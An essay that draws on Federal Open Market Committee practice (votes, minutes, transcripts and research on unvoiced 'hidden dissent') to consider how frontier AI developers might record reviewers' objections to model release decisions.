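# Recording dissent in frontier AI release decisions: what central bank practice suggests

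## Two kinds of committee: setting interest rates and releasing AI models

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the short-term interest rate for the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. Its members vote, and the committee publishes the names of those who voted against a decision, along with the policy they preferred. Companies that build the most capable AI models also make group decisions under uncertainty, especially when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. At these companies, most of the people who review the evidence are employees, and the chief executive usually has the last word. A dissent record is a proposed log of the objections and doubts these reviewers raise and the replies they receive. The FOMC is a natural precedent because the law has required it to record its votes since 1935. However, its members hold their seats on terms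 that very few employees have.

### The Federal Open Market Committee

The FOMC sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans of the balances they keep at the Federal Reserve. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, a change in that rate affects other interest rates, the dollar's exchange rate and the supply of credit, and eventually employment, output and prices. The choice at any one meeting is narrow, since the committee either holds the target range or moves it, often by a quarter of a percentage point, and agrees on a short public statement.

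The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee meets eight times a year. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Kevin Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will deal only with long-run strategy and will not set rates. He said he expects two such meetings in 2028.

The twelve voters are the seven governors, who sit on the Federal Reserve's Board in Washington, and five presidents of Reserve Banks, the system's twelve regional banks. The president of the New York bank always has a vote, and the other eleven presidents share four seats that rotate every year. Presidents without a vote still attend and join the debate, so meetings have nineteen participants when every post is filled.

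The President of the United States nominates governors and the Senate confirms them. A full term lasts fourteen years, and a governor who has served one cannot serve another. According to the Federal Reserve, governors cannot be removed for their views on policy. A Reserve Bank president is the chief executive of a regional bank and serves a five-year term. The bank's directors, except any affiliated with a firm the Fed supervises, make the appointment, and the Board of Governors must approve it. The chairman therefore has a say in who becomes a Reserve Bank president but does not pick his colleagues.

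These routes to office seem to affect how people vote. The St. Louis Fed's *A Timeline of "No" Votes* counts dissents from 1936 to 2016. Reserve Bank presidents dissented 190 times in favour of tighter policy (roughly, higher interest rates) and 37 times in favour of easier policy. Governors dissented 69 times for tighter policy and 125 times for easier policy. Some researchers think governors lean towards low rates because elected politicians appoint them, although the St. Louis Fed says the pattern needs more study. Marriner Eccles was the only person to dissent while serving as chair, which he did three times in the late 1930s.

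### What a release sign-off decides

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. Before the company puts a new model to use, someone has to approve it. The release sign-off is that decision and its supporting documents. It can cover deployment to the public, to paying customers or only inside the company. Internal use is included because a model with access to the developer's own systems can do damage before any customer has seen it.

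A developer can release a model to everyone, start with a small vetted group, switch off some functions, or hold the model back for more testing. It must also decide what to tell the public about the tests.

Part of the evidence comes from capability tests, in which evaluators try to find out whether the model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a company's network, or carry out AI research with little human help. In safeguard tests, staff or hired outsiders try to get past the protections around the model and see how much effort it takes. These protections include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that screen what users send and receive. Someone then has to use all this evidence to estimate the remaining risk, which is how much harm the release could still do with the safeguards in place.

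Much of that estimate is judgement. If a model fails a test of some dangerous skill, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly. If a team of testers attacks a filter for two weeks without getting past it, they have shown only that it can withstand that team for that long. Two competent people can read the same results and reach different conclusions.

The FOMC is in much the same position. Its members receive the same staff briefing and see the same public data, and their disagreements are mostly about how to interpret this information. Álvaro Ortiz and Tomasa Rodrigo, economists at the research arm of the bank BBVA, describe the committee this way in *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), where they set out to measure how much its disagreements reveal.

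The two kinds of committee are less alike in who makes the decision and how easily it can be reversed. The sign-off group is the people who review the safety evidence and either approve a release or advise on it. The decider is the person or body whose approval is final. At the FOMC, the committee is the decider, and the chairman has one of twelve votes. At a developer, the decider is often the chief executive, and the sign-off group may have no vote. The FOMC also reviews its decision every six or seven weeks and can reverse a rate change. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

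### Dissents, reservations and reports of wrongdoing

A dissent is a vote or formal position against a decision, recorded under the member's name. In July 2026 the FOMC voted nine to three to keep its target range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for that meeting record that Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, the presidents of the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas banks, voted against the decision and preferred a range a quarter point higher.

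A reservation is a recorded doubt from someone who supports the decision anyway or has no vote on it. Six weeks before that split, all twelve members had voted to hold the rate. But according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for June, a few participants thought there was a case for raising it, though they supported no change. The minutes, an edited summary of the meeting, leave out their names. Outsiders will have to wait about five years for the transcript to find out whether these participants were the people who dissented in July.

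A dissent differs from a reservation in the formal position a member takes, not in how strongly the member feels, and it need not concern the main question. In April 2026 Hammack, Kashkari and Logan voted against a decision although they agreed with the interest rate in it. They objected to an "easing bias" in the accompanying statement, meaning language that pointed towards future rate cuts (Federal Reserve, 2026). The committee dropped that language in June, but it had acquired a new chairman in between, so it is hard to say how much the dissents contributed. The same thing could easily happen at a developer, where someone might support releasing a model but think the published account of its safety too optimistic.

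A report of wrongdoing is an allegation that somebody broke a law or a binding rule, or deceived people who were relying on them. An employee who finds that a developer's published safety report describes a test nobody ran has wrongdoing to report, even if the model is safe. That employee needs protection from reprisals and an investigator who does not answer to the people involved. Another employee might have watched every test and believe the staff reported them all honestly, but think the results are too weak to justify release. This second employee is not accusing anyone and has a dissent or a reservation to record.

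It seems important to keep disagreements separate from allegations of misconduct. If colleagues treat every objection as an accusation, people will stop objecting over matters of judgement, which are most of what a sign-off group has to discuss. And an allegation of fraud entered in a log of disagreements could reach the manager it concerns. The two will not always be easy to separate, though. Someone whose objection the decider overrules may later conclude that the decider also ignored a company rule, and would then have reason to use both the log and the channel for reporting misconduct.

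### What a record of disagreement is for

One purpose of recording dissent is to improve the decision as it is being made. A person who has to write an objection down must work out what it is, and a decider who has to answer it must at least read it. Long before he became chairman, Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, reviewed the British counterpart of the FOMC at the request of the Bank's governor. He listened to recordings of its meetings and interviewed its members, and he put sound decisions first among the aims of openness. He argued that monetary policy is "a repeatable series of choices", so good deliberation may not rescue any particular decision, but nothing can replace it over the long run. AI developers also make release decisions repeatedly, though less regularly.

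Another purpose is accountability. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires the Federal Reserve's Board to keep a complete record of the FOMC's policy actions, including the votes and the reasons for each action, and to send a copy to Congress every year. Legislators can then see who supported a decision that turned out badly, and why. If a released model caused serious harm, a company's directors or a regulator would similarly want to know whether anyone had warned of it and what answer they got.

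Outsiders who have no interest in blame may still want to know how solid a decision is, and Ortiz and Rodrigo provide some evidence that recorded disagreement can help them. They added a measure of the disagreement that appears in the FOMC's minutes but not in its votes to a forecasting model built on 123 public economic series, which cut the model's error in forecasting economic growth by roughly 4 to 6 percent. Adding the committee's own statements about the balance of risks did not improve the forecasts. Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed their main tests before running any forecasts, which makes the result more credible than most of its kind. But the gain is modest and comes from one country, and a second measure of disagreement, based on words such as "most" and "several" in the committee's risk assessments, did not produce the same gain. It is also unclear how anyone would run a similar check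 on AI releases, because growth figures come out every quarter, whereas the harm that a sign-off group worries about may be rare or may surface years later.

Warsh himself lists four aims: sound decisions, accountability, effective communication and the historical record. The last two both amount to informing outsiders, communication soon after the decision and the record much later.

These purposes can conflict. Warsh's extreme case is a committee that meets on live television. Outsiders would learn everything at once, but members would probably stop thinking aloud, changing their minds or trying out arguments they did not yet believe. A real example is the Fed's agreement in 1993, under pressure from Congress, to publish transcripts of FOMC meetings after five years. This improved accountability, but Ortiz and Rodrigo estimate that it halved the disagreement recorded in the minutes. Members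 may have come to disagree less, or they may have voiced less of what they thought. The second would be a loss both to the discussion and to outsiders trying to learn from it.

Warsh thought timing could ease most of the conflict. He recommended that the Bank of England announce its votes at once and publish transcripts of the final, decision-making session after five to ten years. He also recommended that the freer discussion the day before not be recorded or transcribed. A frontier developer could likewise set different delays for different readers, but five years is probably too long, since the model will almost certainly be obsolete by then.

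### Where independence comes in

The protections for FOMC members are under strain. In October 2026 the governor Lisa Cook cast her first dissent, joining Hammack in voting for a higher rate. President Trump, who wants lower rates, was trying to fire her at the time. Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that the White House was preparing a hearing on allegations of mortgage fraud, which her lawyers call a pretext, and that the Supreme Court had already sided with her against an earlier attempt to remove her. Long terms do not by themselves produce dissent, since Irwin notes that governors in recent decades had mostly followed the chair until 2024. But Cook could vote against the president's wishes and keep her seat, at least for now. At an AI company, an employee who opposes a release may be opposing the person who can fire them, and may also own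 shares that would gain from the launch.

Anyone designing a dissent record therefore has to work out which parts of the FOMC's practice depend on its members' independence. Writing down the reasons for a decision does not obviously require a fourteen-year term, but members very likely need independence, or some substitute for it, to vote against a decision by name.

The right to vote may matter less than one would expect. Ortiz and Rodrigo found that the same Reserve Bank president expresses as much disagreement in years without a vote as in years with one, although they warn that their tests could have missed a modest difference. This is mildly encouraging for sign-off groups that only advise. But a president who rotates off the voting list still has a five-year term and a bank to run. All nineteen FOMC participants have similar job security, so the committee offers no direct evidence on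 how freely people disagree without it.

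## How the Federal Open Market Committee records a disagreement

Each FOMC meeting produces several documents, written by different people and released at different times, from the afternoon of the vote to about five years later. A disagreement can appear in one document but not in another.

### From the staff papers to the vote

In the days before a meeting, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, who have no vote, send the participants a forecast, some alternative scenarios and a set of policy options. These papers, which insiders call the Tealbook, stay inside the Fed for about five years. The minutes summarise the staff's forecast, mostly in words, but leave out the policy options. An outsider reading about a dissent soon after a meeting therefore cannot tell whether the dissenter's preferred policy was among the staff's options. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*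 (Koroes, 2026) reports that the former official, Robert Hetzel, wants the Fed to publish both the Tealbook and the transcripts sooner, to make the committee more accountable.

At four meetings a year, participants also submit their own projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate, which the committee publishes without names. As Ortiz and Rodrigo explain, it reports the full range of projections and a "central tendency", which leaves out the three highest and the three lowest. A reader who looks only at the central tendency misses the projections of the people most likely to disagree. A participant can even decline to submit projections without being named. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026* (2026), "almost all" participants submitted projections at Warsh's first meeting as chairman, so at least one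 did not, but the minutes do not identify the person.

The meeting has two rounds of discussion. In the first, participants describe how they see the economy and the risks to it. In the second, they state the policy they prefer. Presidents without a vote speak in both. The chair then puts a proposal to the committee, the secretary calls the roll, and the twelve members answer aloud, with the chair going first. A member who means to dissent has usually said so in the second round, so the vote rarely surprises anyone.

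Committee members approve the interest rate and the public statement in a single vote. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes for April 2026, members voted to approve an instruction to the New York Fed, which carries out the committee's trades, and the vote "also encompassed approval of the statement" to the public. A member who supports the rate but objects to the statement can either vote for both despite the objection or vote against both.

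### The statement, the minutes and the transcript

The committee releases its statement at 2 p.m. on the day of the decision. Staff draft alternative versions beforehand, participants can suggest changes, and the members vote on the version the chair puts forward. The statement names each dissenter and describes in a clause what that person would have preferred. It usually omits the dissenters' reasons, and it does not show what the nonvoting Reserve Bank presidents thought.

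The minutes come out three weeks after the meeting. The committee's staff secretariat drafts them, and participants can ask for corrections. The members then approve the text by notation vote, which they cast in writing between meetings. They approved the March 2026 minutes unanimously on 7 April, the day before publication was due. Governor Stephen Miran had dissented at that meeting but voted to approve the minutes, so he presumably found their account of the discussion acceptable. The vote is a useful safeguard because a dissenter who thought the summary unfair could refuse to approve it. Presidents without a vote can comment on a draft but cannot vote on the final text, although the minutes report their views too.

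The minutes name people in the attendance list and the record of the vote, but elsewhere attribute views to groups of "participants". They tend to place opposing views side by side. In the April minutes, several participants thought slow job growth was not a sign of a fragile labour market, while a few thought it might be. The minutes don't show whether either group answered the other, or whether anyone changed their mind during the meeting.

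The transcript attaches a name to every remark, and outsiders need it to follow an objection from the person who raised it to the person who replied, if anyone did. Staff prepare it from an audio recording and lightly edit the wording, and participants have a few weeks to check it for accuracy. The Fed removes a small amount of confidential material and publishes each year's transcripts together after about five years, so those for 2026 should appear around the start of 2032.

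A dissenter who does not want to wait can publish an explanation alone. Hammack, of the Cleveland Fed, did this two days after the April 2026 vote. The committee's documents contain one clause about her position, and the *Statement from Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland President Beth Hammack* (2026) explains her reasoning at more length. An FOMC member like Hammack can do this because she has her own institution, with a website and press office. An employee of an AI company who posted a personal account of why a release was a mistake would have no such institution behind them.

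### How the minutes count people

In the minutes, "members" are the twelve people who vote, and "participants" are all those, up to nineteen, who take part in the policy discussion. A sentence about participants therefore combines the views of voters and non-voters without distinguishing them.

The minutes sometimes give numbers for members, but for participants they nearly always use words such as "a few", "several", "some", "many" and "most". A reader can work out a rough order from sentences that describe one group as part of another. In the April minutes, "a few" participants are part of a group of "several", and "several" are part of a group of "many". In another passage, "a few" are part of a group of "some". A sentence in the October minutes seems to include "several" in "some", though it can be read differently. "Most" and "a majority" mean more than half, which is ten or more when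 all nineteen participants are present. "Almost all" can mean everyone but one person. In April, almost all participants supported holding the rate, and the only other preference in the minutes was from "one participant", who wanted to lower it.

That example also shows how anonymity can fail. The minutes do not name the one participant who argued that policy was too restrictive when the job market might weaken. But anyone who had read the statement published three weeks earlier knew that Miran was the only member who had voted for a cut. Leaving out names protects people when several of them share a view, and a sign-off group at an AI developer might have only six or eight members.

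Counting words such as "a few" also leave out how strongly participants held a view, and they cover only those who expressed it. If "a few participants" warned of a risk, the others may have disagreed, or may have agreed and seen no need to repeat the point.

Mixing voters with non-voters can mislead readers who want to know what the committee will do next. In November 2025, The Standard's *Many Fed policymakers at last meeting were opposed to December rate cut* reported that the minutes of the October meeting suggested many of the nineteen policymakers did not support another cut in December, but did not indicate how the twelve voters divided. The committee cut the rate in December, and only two of the twelve voted to leave it unchanged. Some policymakers may have changed their minds in the six weeks between the meetings.

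### April 2026: supporting the rate and objecting to the statement

On 29 April 2026, at Jerome Powell's last meeting as chair, the committee voted eight to four to keep its target range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. No meeting since October 1992 had produced as many dissents, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). The four members dissented for different reasons. The Federal Reserve's statement that afternoon (2026) shows that Miran wanted to lower the range by a quarter of a percentage point, while Hammack, Kashkari and Logan objected only to the statement's easing bias.

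The disputed sentence described what the committee would consider in deciding the "extent and timing of additional adjustments" to the rate. The committee's most recent adjustments had all been cuts, so a reader would take "additional" to mean more cuts. Hammack explained that the committee had adopted this language to signal a pause in its rate cuts, not an end to them. She thought the outlook had become too uncertain to keep suggesting more cuts.

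The members had one vote on the whole package, so the tally of eight to four combined two disputes, which the minutes record separately. Eleven of the twelve members agreed to hold the rate. Nine accepted the sentence about additional adjustments, and three would have preferred something more "two-sided". Since only eight people voted for the package, the ninth must be Miran, who dissented over the rate but accepted the hint of cuts. Someone who saw only the vote might have wrongly thought the committee was deeply split over that day's rate.

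The minutes also record that "many participants" would have preferred to remove the hint. "Many" almost certainly means more than the three who dissented, so others shared the objection without dissenting. They may have been presidents without a vote, or members who disliked the sentence but did not think it worth voting against the decision. When the committee dropped the language in June, "most participants" preferred not to repeat it, according to a summary of the minutes by Newsquawk (2026). Support for the dissenters' position therefore seems to have grown within seven weeks.

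A developer would create the same confusion if it asked its reviewers for a single approval covering both a model's deployment and its safety report. The FOMC handles this by adding a clause about what each dissenter wanted and by counting the two disputes separately in the minutes, but separate votes would be simpler.

### October 2026: the vote beside the minutes

The committee met again on 27 and 28 October 2026, having raised its target range by a quarter point in September. It voted ten to two to keep the range at 3.75 to 4 percent, according to the full statement reproduced in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). Cook and Hammack voted against, preferring to raise the range by another quarter point. The committee published nothing else about the disagreement on the day of the decision.

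Describing the discussion at his press conference that afternoon, Warsh said there was an "overwhelming consensus" that the committee's "monetary medicine" was starting to work "some", but added that there were no firm conclusions (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady as a governor and president dissent together*).

The minutes appeared on 18 November, and the passages quoted by Rogers (2026), in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*, describe a wider range of views:

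- "Some participants" favoured a quarter-point rise. They thought inflation was still too high and saw few signs of it abating.
- "A few" people within that group warned that waiting could let high inflation become entrenched, or force the committee into a larger and more disruptive rise later.
- "A few participants" supported holding the rate but thought the decision was a close call.
- "Some participants" observed that investors already expected rises in December and in 2027, which roughly matched the path they themselves thought appropriate. "Several" believed this made it less risky to wait.

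The group that favoured a rise in October included "a few" people who gave the extra warning, so it was probably larger than "a few". If "a few" means at least three, the group probably had at least four members, and at least two of them did not dissent. The simplest explanation is that they were presidents without a vote, but the minutes do not rule out that a voting member favoured a rise and went along with the majority. Kashkari and Logan had both voted for a rise in July and voted to hold in October. Perhaps the September increase satisfied them, or they were among those who found the decision close. Outsiders will probably not know before 2032.

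A few participants supported the decision but expressed a reservation by calling it close. Readers can easily lose track of who held that doubt, because words like "a few" tend to be the first to go when a summary is itself summarized. The line under the headline of Rogers's article, for example, describes the decision as a close call and attributes this to "the record", when it was the opinion of a few participants.

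Much of the disagreement was also about timing. Some of those who voted to hold may well have thought that rates should go up soon. If so, the two sides differed by about six weeks on when to raise them. The vote could not show this because it covered only the October decision.

A listener on 28 October would have thought the committee was more united than the minutes show. Warsh's account does not flatly contradict the minutes, since higher rates could be starting to have an effect even if some people in the room could not yet see it in inflation. But nobody approves the chairman's summary before he gives it at a press conference, whereas the members have to approve the minutes. At an AI company it would similarly be risky to rely on the chief executive's own description of how much the reviewers agreed.

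### The run of dissents since 2025

October's vote came after nearly two years in which dissent was common. The table lists every meeting with a dissent since the start of 2025 and the two unanimous meetings under Warsh. It omits the meetings of January, May and June 2025, which were also unanimous.

| Meeting | Decision | Vote | Dissenters and what they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Hold the rate, shrink bond holdings more slowly | 11–1 | Waller: same rate, no slowdown in shrinking the bond holdings |
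| July 2025 | Hold | 9–2 | Bowman, Waller: quarter-point cut |
| September 2025 | Quarter-point cut | 11–1 | Miran: half-point cut |
| October 2025 | Quarter-point cut | 10–2 | Miran: half-point cut; Schmid: no cut |
| December 2025 | Quarter-point cut | 9–3 | Miran: half-point cut; Goolsbee, Schmid: no cut |
| January 2026 | Hold | 10–2 | Miran, Waller: quarter-point cut |
| March 2026 | Hold | 11–1 | Miran: quarter-point cut |
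| April 2026 | Hold | 8–4 | Miran: quarter-point cut; Hammack, Kashkari, Logan: same rate, no hint of cuts |
| June 2026 (Warsh's first as chairman) | Hold | 12–0 | None |
| July 2026 | Hold | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari, Logan: quarter-point rise |
| September 2026 | Quarter-point rise | 12–0 | None |
| October 2026 | Hold | 10–2 | Cook, Hammack: quarter-point rise |

That makes 21 dissents in fifteen meetings, ten of which had at least one. Miran dissented at six meetings in a row, each time wanting a lower rate than the majority chose. Outsiders presumably learned less from his sixth dissent than from his first. But a record that names dissenters at least lets them see that the same person keeps objecting, which a count alone would hide.

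The vote totals also don't show which way the dissenters wanted policy to move. Up to March 2026 most wanted lower rates, but since April 2026 nearly all the pressure has been for tighter policy. At the October 2025 meeting, described in American Banker's *Fed's rate cut trajectory unclear as dueling dissents emerge*, Miran wanted a larger cut and Jeffrey Schmid, the president of the Kansas City Fed, wanted none. The vote was ten to two, as it was in October 2026, when both dissenters were on the same side. Gioino reports that a governor and a Reserve Bank president had not dissented on the same side since October 1992.

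Warsh asked for a "good family fight" when he became Fed chair. After the July meeting, Burns (2026), in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*, reported that no Fed leader since the 1970s had met so much opposition so early. Powell did not face a dissent until his eleventh meeting as chair. The state of the economy probably explains more of the dissent under Warsh than the chair's style does. The three people who dissented in July had also dissented in April, under Powell, and for much the same reason. Inflation was high, and they worried that the committee was too relaxed about it.

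A unanimous vote is also weak evidence that people agree. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) reports that the committee voted unanimously in June 2026, but the minutes showed it was divided over where rates should go next. Some were worried about price pressures from AI investment, while others were confident that cheaper energy would bring inflation down.

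### What has changed under Warsh

The clearest change so far is to the statement, which until April ended by naming everyone who had voted for and against. The statement the Federal Reserve (2026) issued in June opens with the tally, and those for July and October name only the dissenters. Readers lose little, because they can work out who was in the majority from the Fed's published list of voting members. They also see immediately that members disagreed, although they still have to read to the end to find out what the disagreement was about.

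The statement is now shorter and no longer contains the kind of guidance about future rates that caused trouble in April. According to Newsquawk, a majority of participants at the June meeting saw advantages in a shorter text. Members now have fewer sentences to object to, so dissents over wording could fall because the committee has stopped describing where rates are heading in the statement, even if members still disagree about it.

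The minutes and transcripts have not visibly changed. The minutes for the June and October meetings each came out exactly three weeks after the decision and used the usual counting words. But both kinds of record are under review. Warsh has set up a task force on communications, and the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) lists its leaders as Peter Fisher, a business school professor; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reported that the review would cover the minutes, transcripts, projections and press conference, and that Warsh expected recommendations by the end of 2026. Warsh declined to say which practices he would like to change or drop.

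In 2014 he advised the Bank of England to leave its freer first-day discussion unrecorded, which suggests that he might accept a shorter record for the sake of franker debate. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, is wary of too much secrecy. In American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* he argued that the public and legislators need to understand why the Fed acts as it does, and that being "completely opaque" would not help accountability. Hetzel would go further than Kohn and have the Fed publish its internal papers and transcripts sooner.

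## How much disagreement the votes leave out

Transcripts let researchers compare what FOMC members said before a vote with how they voted. Some have read the transcripts and noted who argued for a different policy. Others have trained a language model to recognise speech that resembles a dissenter's. They all find more disagreement in the discussion than in the votes, but they differ on how much more, and the best-known estimate contained an error.

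### Dissenting votes since 1936

*Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) compiles every dissent from 1936, when the committee took its modern form, to 2013. Dissents were rare for the first twenty years and began to increase in the late 1950s. They rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. At other times, the number of dissents was not correlated with either. The St. Louis Fed describes the relationship between economic conditions and dissents from 1957 to 2013 as "not strong".

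Thornton and Wheelock also found that dissenters often disagreed with the majority about how to achieve the committee's goals, or about how tight policy already was. The wording of the committee's instructions to the manager of its trading operations seems to have affected the number of dissents too, so the count depends partly on what the committee asks its members to approve.

An updated version of this dataset, which Tsang and Yang (2025) describe in *Agree to Disagree*, contains 503 dissents up to September 2025. The 17 since then bring the total to 520. Of the 503, 269 were for tighter policy, 172 for easier policy and 62 for neither. Charles Plosser's dissent in September 2014, one of the 62, was about the wording of the statement.

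The direction of a dissent can mislead even when it is clear. Jerry Jordan dissented for easier policy in October 1992 and for tighter policy in March 1994. Tsang and Yang argue that he was consistent, because both times he wanted the committee to follow a more credible and systematic policy. A reader would need to know his reasons as well as his votes to see this consistency.

### What members said under Greenspan

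Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared votes with what participants said in meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Greenspan would propose an interest rate and a "bias", a phrase in the committee's instructions about which way it was more likely to move the rate next. Meade recorded the policy preferences that voters and non-voters stated explicitly in the second round of each discussion and compared each one with Greenspan's proposal.

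She originally reported that members disagreed aloud about the rate roughly 30 percent of the time, although only 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents. Suppose that everyone who dissented had also disagreed aloud. The remaining 22.5 points of disagreement must then have come from the 92.5 percent of votes that were yes votes:

(0.30 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075) ≈ 0.24

On these figures, a member who voted yes had disagreed aloud about a quarter of the time.

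But the economists Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni found that Meade's figures for voiced disagreement were wrong, and she later published a correction. The abstract of her original article still gives the old figure.

| Share who disagreed with Greenspan's proposal | Original article | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, on the interest rate | 28% | 11.8% |
| Non-voters, on the interest rate | 34% | 19.3% |
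| Voters, on the bias | 49% | 19.1% |
| Non-voters, on the bias | 44% | 20.3% |
| Official dissents (rate and bias together) | 7.5% | 7.5% |

With the corrected figures, the same calculation gives about 4.6 percent for the rate and 12.5 percent for the bias. Both figures are probably too low, because one official vote covered both the rate and the bias. For example, some dissenters may have objected only to the bias, and the calculation for the rate would then wrongly subtract them.

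The estimated share of yes voters who had disagreed about the rate, the bias or both depends on how much the two kinds of disagreement overlapped. If everyone who disliked the rate also disliked the bias, the share is still 12.5 percent. If nobody disliked both, the two kinds of disagreement add up to 30.9 percent of voters, and the share is about 25 percent. The old figure of 24 percent is therefore near the upper limit for disagreement of any kind, and much too high for disagreement about the rate.

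Meade says her main conclusions still hold, and the corrected figures do leave a clear gap between spoken disagreement and dissenting votes. Most of the disagreement about the rate that the votes left out came from people who could not vote. Converted from percentages back into counts, the figures show that non-voters disagreed about the rate roughly 92 times, none of which could appear in a vote. Voters disagreed aloud about the rate roughly 86 times and dissented about 55 times, so the votes may have captured as much as two-thirds of their disagreement.

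Non-voters also disagreed about the interest rate more often than voters did, but Ortiz and Rodrigo attribute the gap since 1990 to the mix of people in each group, not to the lack of a vote.

In December 2025, two voting members of the Fed's rate-setting committee opposed a rate cut as unnecessary. Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) reported that a much larger group of non-voting regional Fed presidents had signalled that they opposed it too. If an AI developer's sign-off group only advises the chief executive, its members have no vote either, so a record of votes would leave out any disagreement among them.

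### Why members disagree and still vote yes

Meade suggests that members mention small differences with the chair but vote against the decision only if the difference is large. They may think that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed, or that they should support a chair who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also speak up mainly to influence the next decision. Meade cites a study that found a similar pattern in the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when justices dissented in 9 percent of published decisions but 40 percent of the votes they took in private.

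Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) found in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* that large disagreements rarely led to dissents in an earlier period, which suggests that the threshold explanation is incomplete. At least two research assistants read the record of each of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990, and the economists made the final classifications. When a participant endorsed one of the options in the staff's briefing paper, the economists translated it into an interest rate. They could assign a preferred rate in 3,008 of 4,772 cases.

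About 18 percent of participants ended the discussion preferring a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the committee's choice, and the share was similar among voters. Only 8 percent of votes were dissents. If all the dissenters were among the 18 percent, about 11 percent of yes votes came from members who preferred a rate at least that far from the one they voted for. This is higher than the corrected Greenspan figure, but the period and method are different.

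A member whose preferred interest rate was a full percentage point from the committee's choice was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent than one who agreed with it. Who chaired the committee mattered at least as much. Members were almost 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller, in the late 1970s, than under William McChesney Martin in the 1960s. A committee with few dissents may therefore still have serious disagreements.

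Howes and colleagues also found that dissenters had less influence afterwards. Each dissent in the previous four meetings weakened the link between a member's preferences and the committee's decisions by almost a fifth. They think this is a punishment that discourages dissent, but they acknowledge that members may instead dissent once they realise they have already lost the argument. The data fit both explanations. If committee members with secure jobs were punished for dissenting, an AI developer's employees would have more to fear.

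### Scoring speech with a language model

Hidden dissent is disagreement that someone voices in the discussion but that does not appear in the vote. Tsang and Yang built an index of it in five steps:

1. They took the transcripts of 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018 and grouped together everything each voting member said at a meeting. After dropping very short contributions they had 3,523 examples, of which 244 ended in a no vote.
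2. They used an existing language model to convert each sentence into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They trained a new model to predict each member's vote by comparing the member's sentences with the chair's. They used the chair's remarks as a stand-in for the decision, since the chair consistently votes with the majority.
4. They took the model's estimate of the probability of a no vote, between 0 and 1, as the member's hidden dissent score. The score for a meeting is the average over its voting members.
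5. They trained a separate model to predict a meeting's score from its minutes, so that they could score recent meetings without waiting five years for the transcripts.

The scores pick up disagreement that the votes miss. In May 1998 Cathy Minehan, the president of the Boston Fed, argued for tighter policy and then voted to leave it unchanged. Scores tend to be higher when inflation is rising, whereas the votes show no reliable relationship with inflation. Scores from the minutes also rose clearly in the second half of 2022, during a series of very large rate increases, but the votes were unanimous from July 2022 until September 2024, according to EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026).

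The minutes seem to preserve most of what the index measures. In meetings that Tsang and Yang held back from training, scores from the minutes explained about 70 percent of the variation in scores from the transcripts.

The average member's score of 0.32 overstates the chance of dissent because Tsang and Yang trained the model on equal numbers of votes for and against, although votes against are only about 7 percent of the total. A score of 0.32 means odds of 0.32 to 0.68, or about 0.47. Multiplying by the true ratio of votes against to votes for (244 to 3,279, or 0.074) gives odds of 0.035. If the model is otherwise well calibrated, a member with an average score had about a 3 percent chance of dissenting. The index is useful for comparing meetings, but it does not give the share of members who disagreed.

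The model predicted 84 percent of votes correctly on data it had not seen, but always predicting yes would be correct 93 percent of the time with the usual mix of votes. Accuracy alone does not show how well the model finds the rare dissenters.

Tsang and Yang note that the index measures how strongly members disagree but not whether they want higher or lower rates, because 244 dissenting votes are too few to divide by direction. A meeting's score also includes the members who voted no, so it doesn't measure only hidden disagreement. And the model can't score disagreement that a member never voiced.

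### Forecasting growth from recorded disagreement

Ortiz and Rodrigo's forecasting test is the best evidence that hidden dissent contains useful information. They used the minutes-based version of their index, with only minutes from the quarter before each forecast, to make 70 forecasts of average US growth over the following year. The outcomes ran from late 2008 to early 2026.

Each model forecast 19 percentiles of growth, from the 5th to the 95th, and each percentile was scored separately. For the 25th percentile, the penalty was 0.75 for every percentage point by which growth fell below the forecast and 0.25 for every point by which it exceeded the forecast. A model scores best if growth falls below its 25th-percentile forecast a quarter of the time.

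Adding hidden dissent to the model's 123 public economic series reduced the total forecast error by 4.1 percent, or by 5.9 percent when the model also included a measure of financial conditions. The gain was largest in the middle of the range, at 5.6 percent without that measure and 8.3 percent with it. Neither the share of members who voted no nor the committee's published growth projections improved the forecasts.

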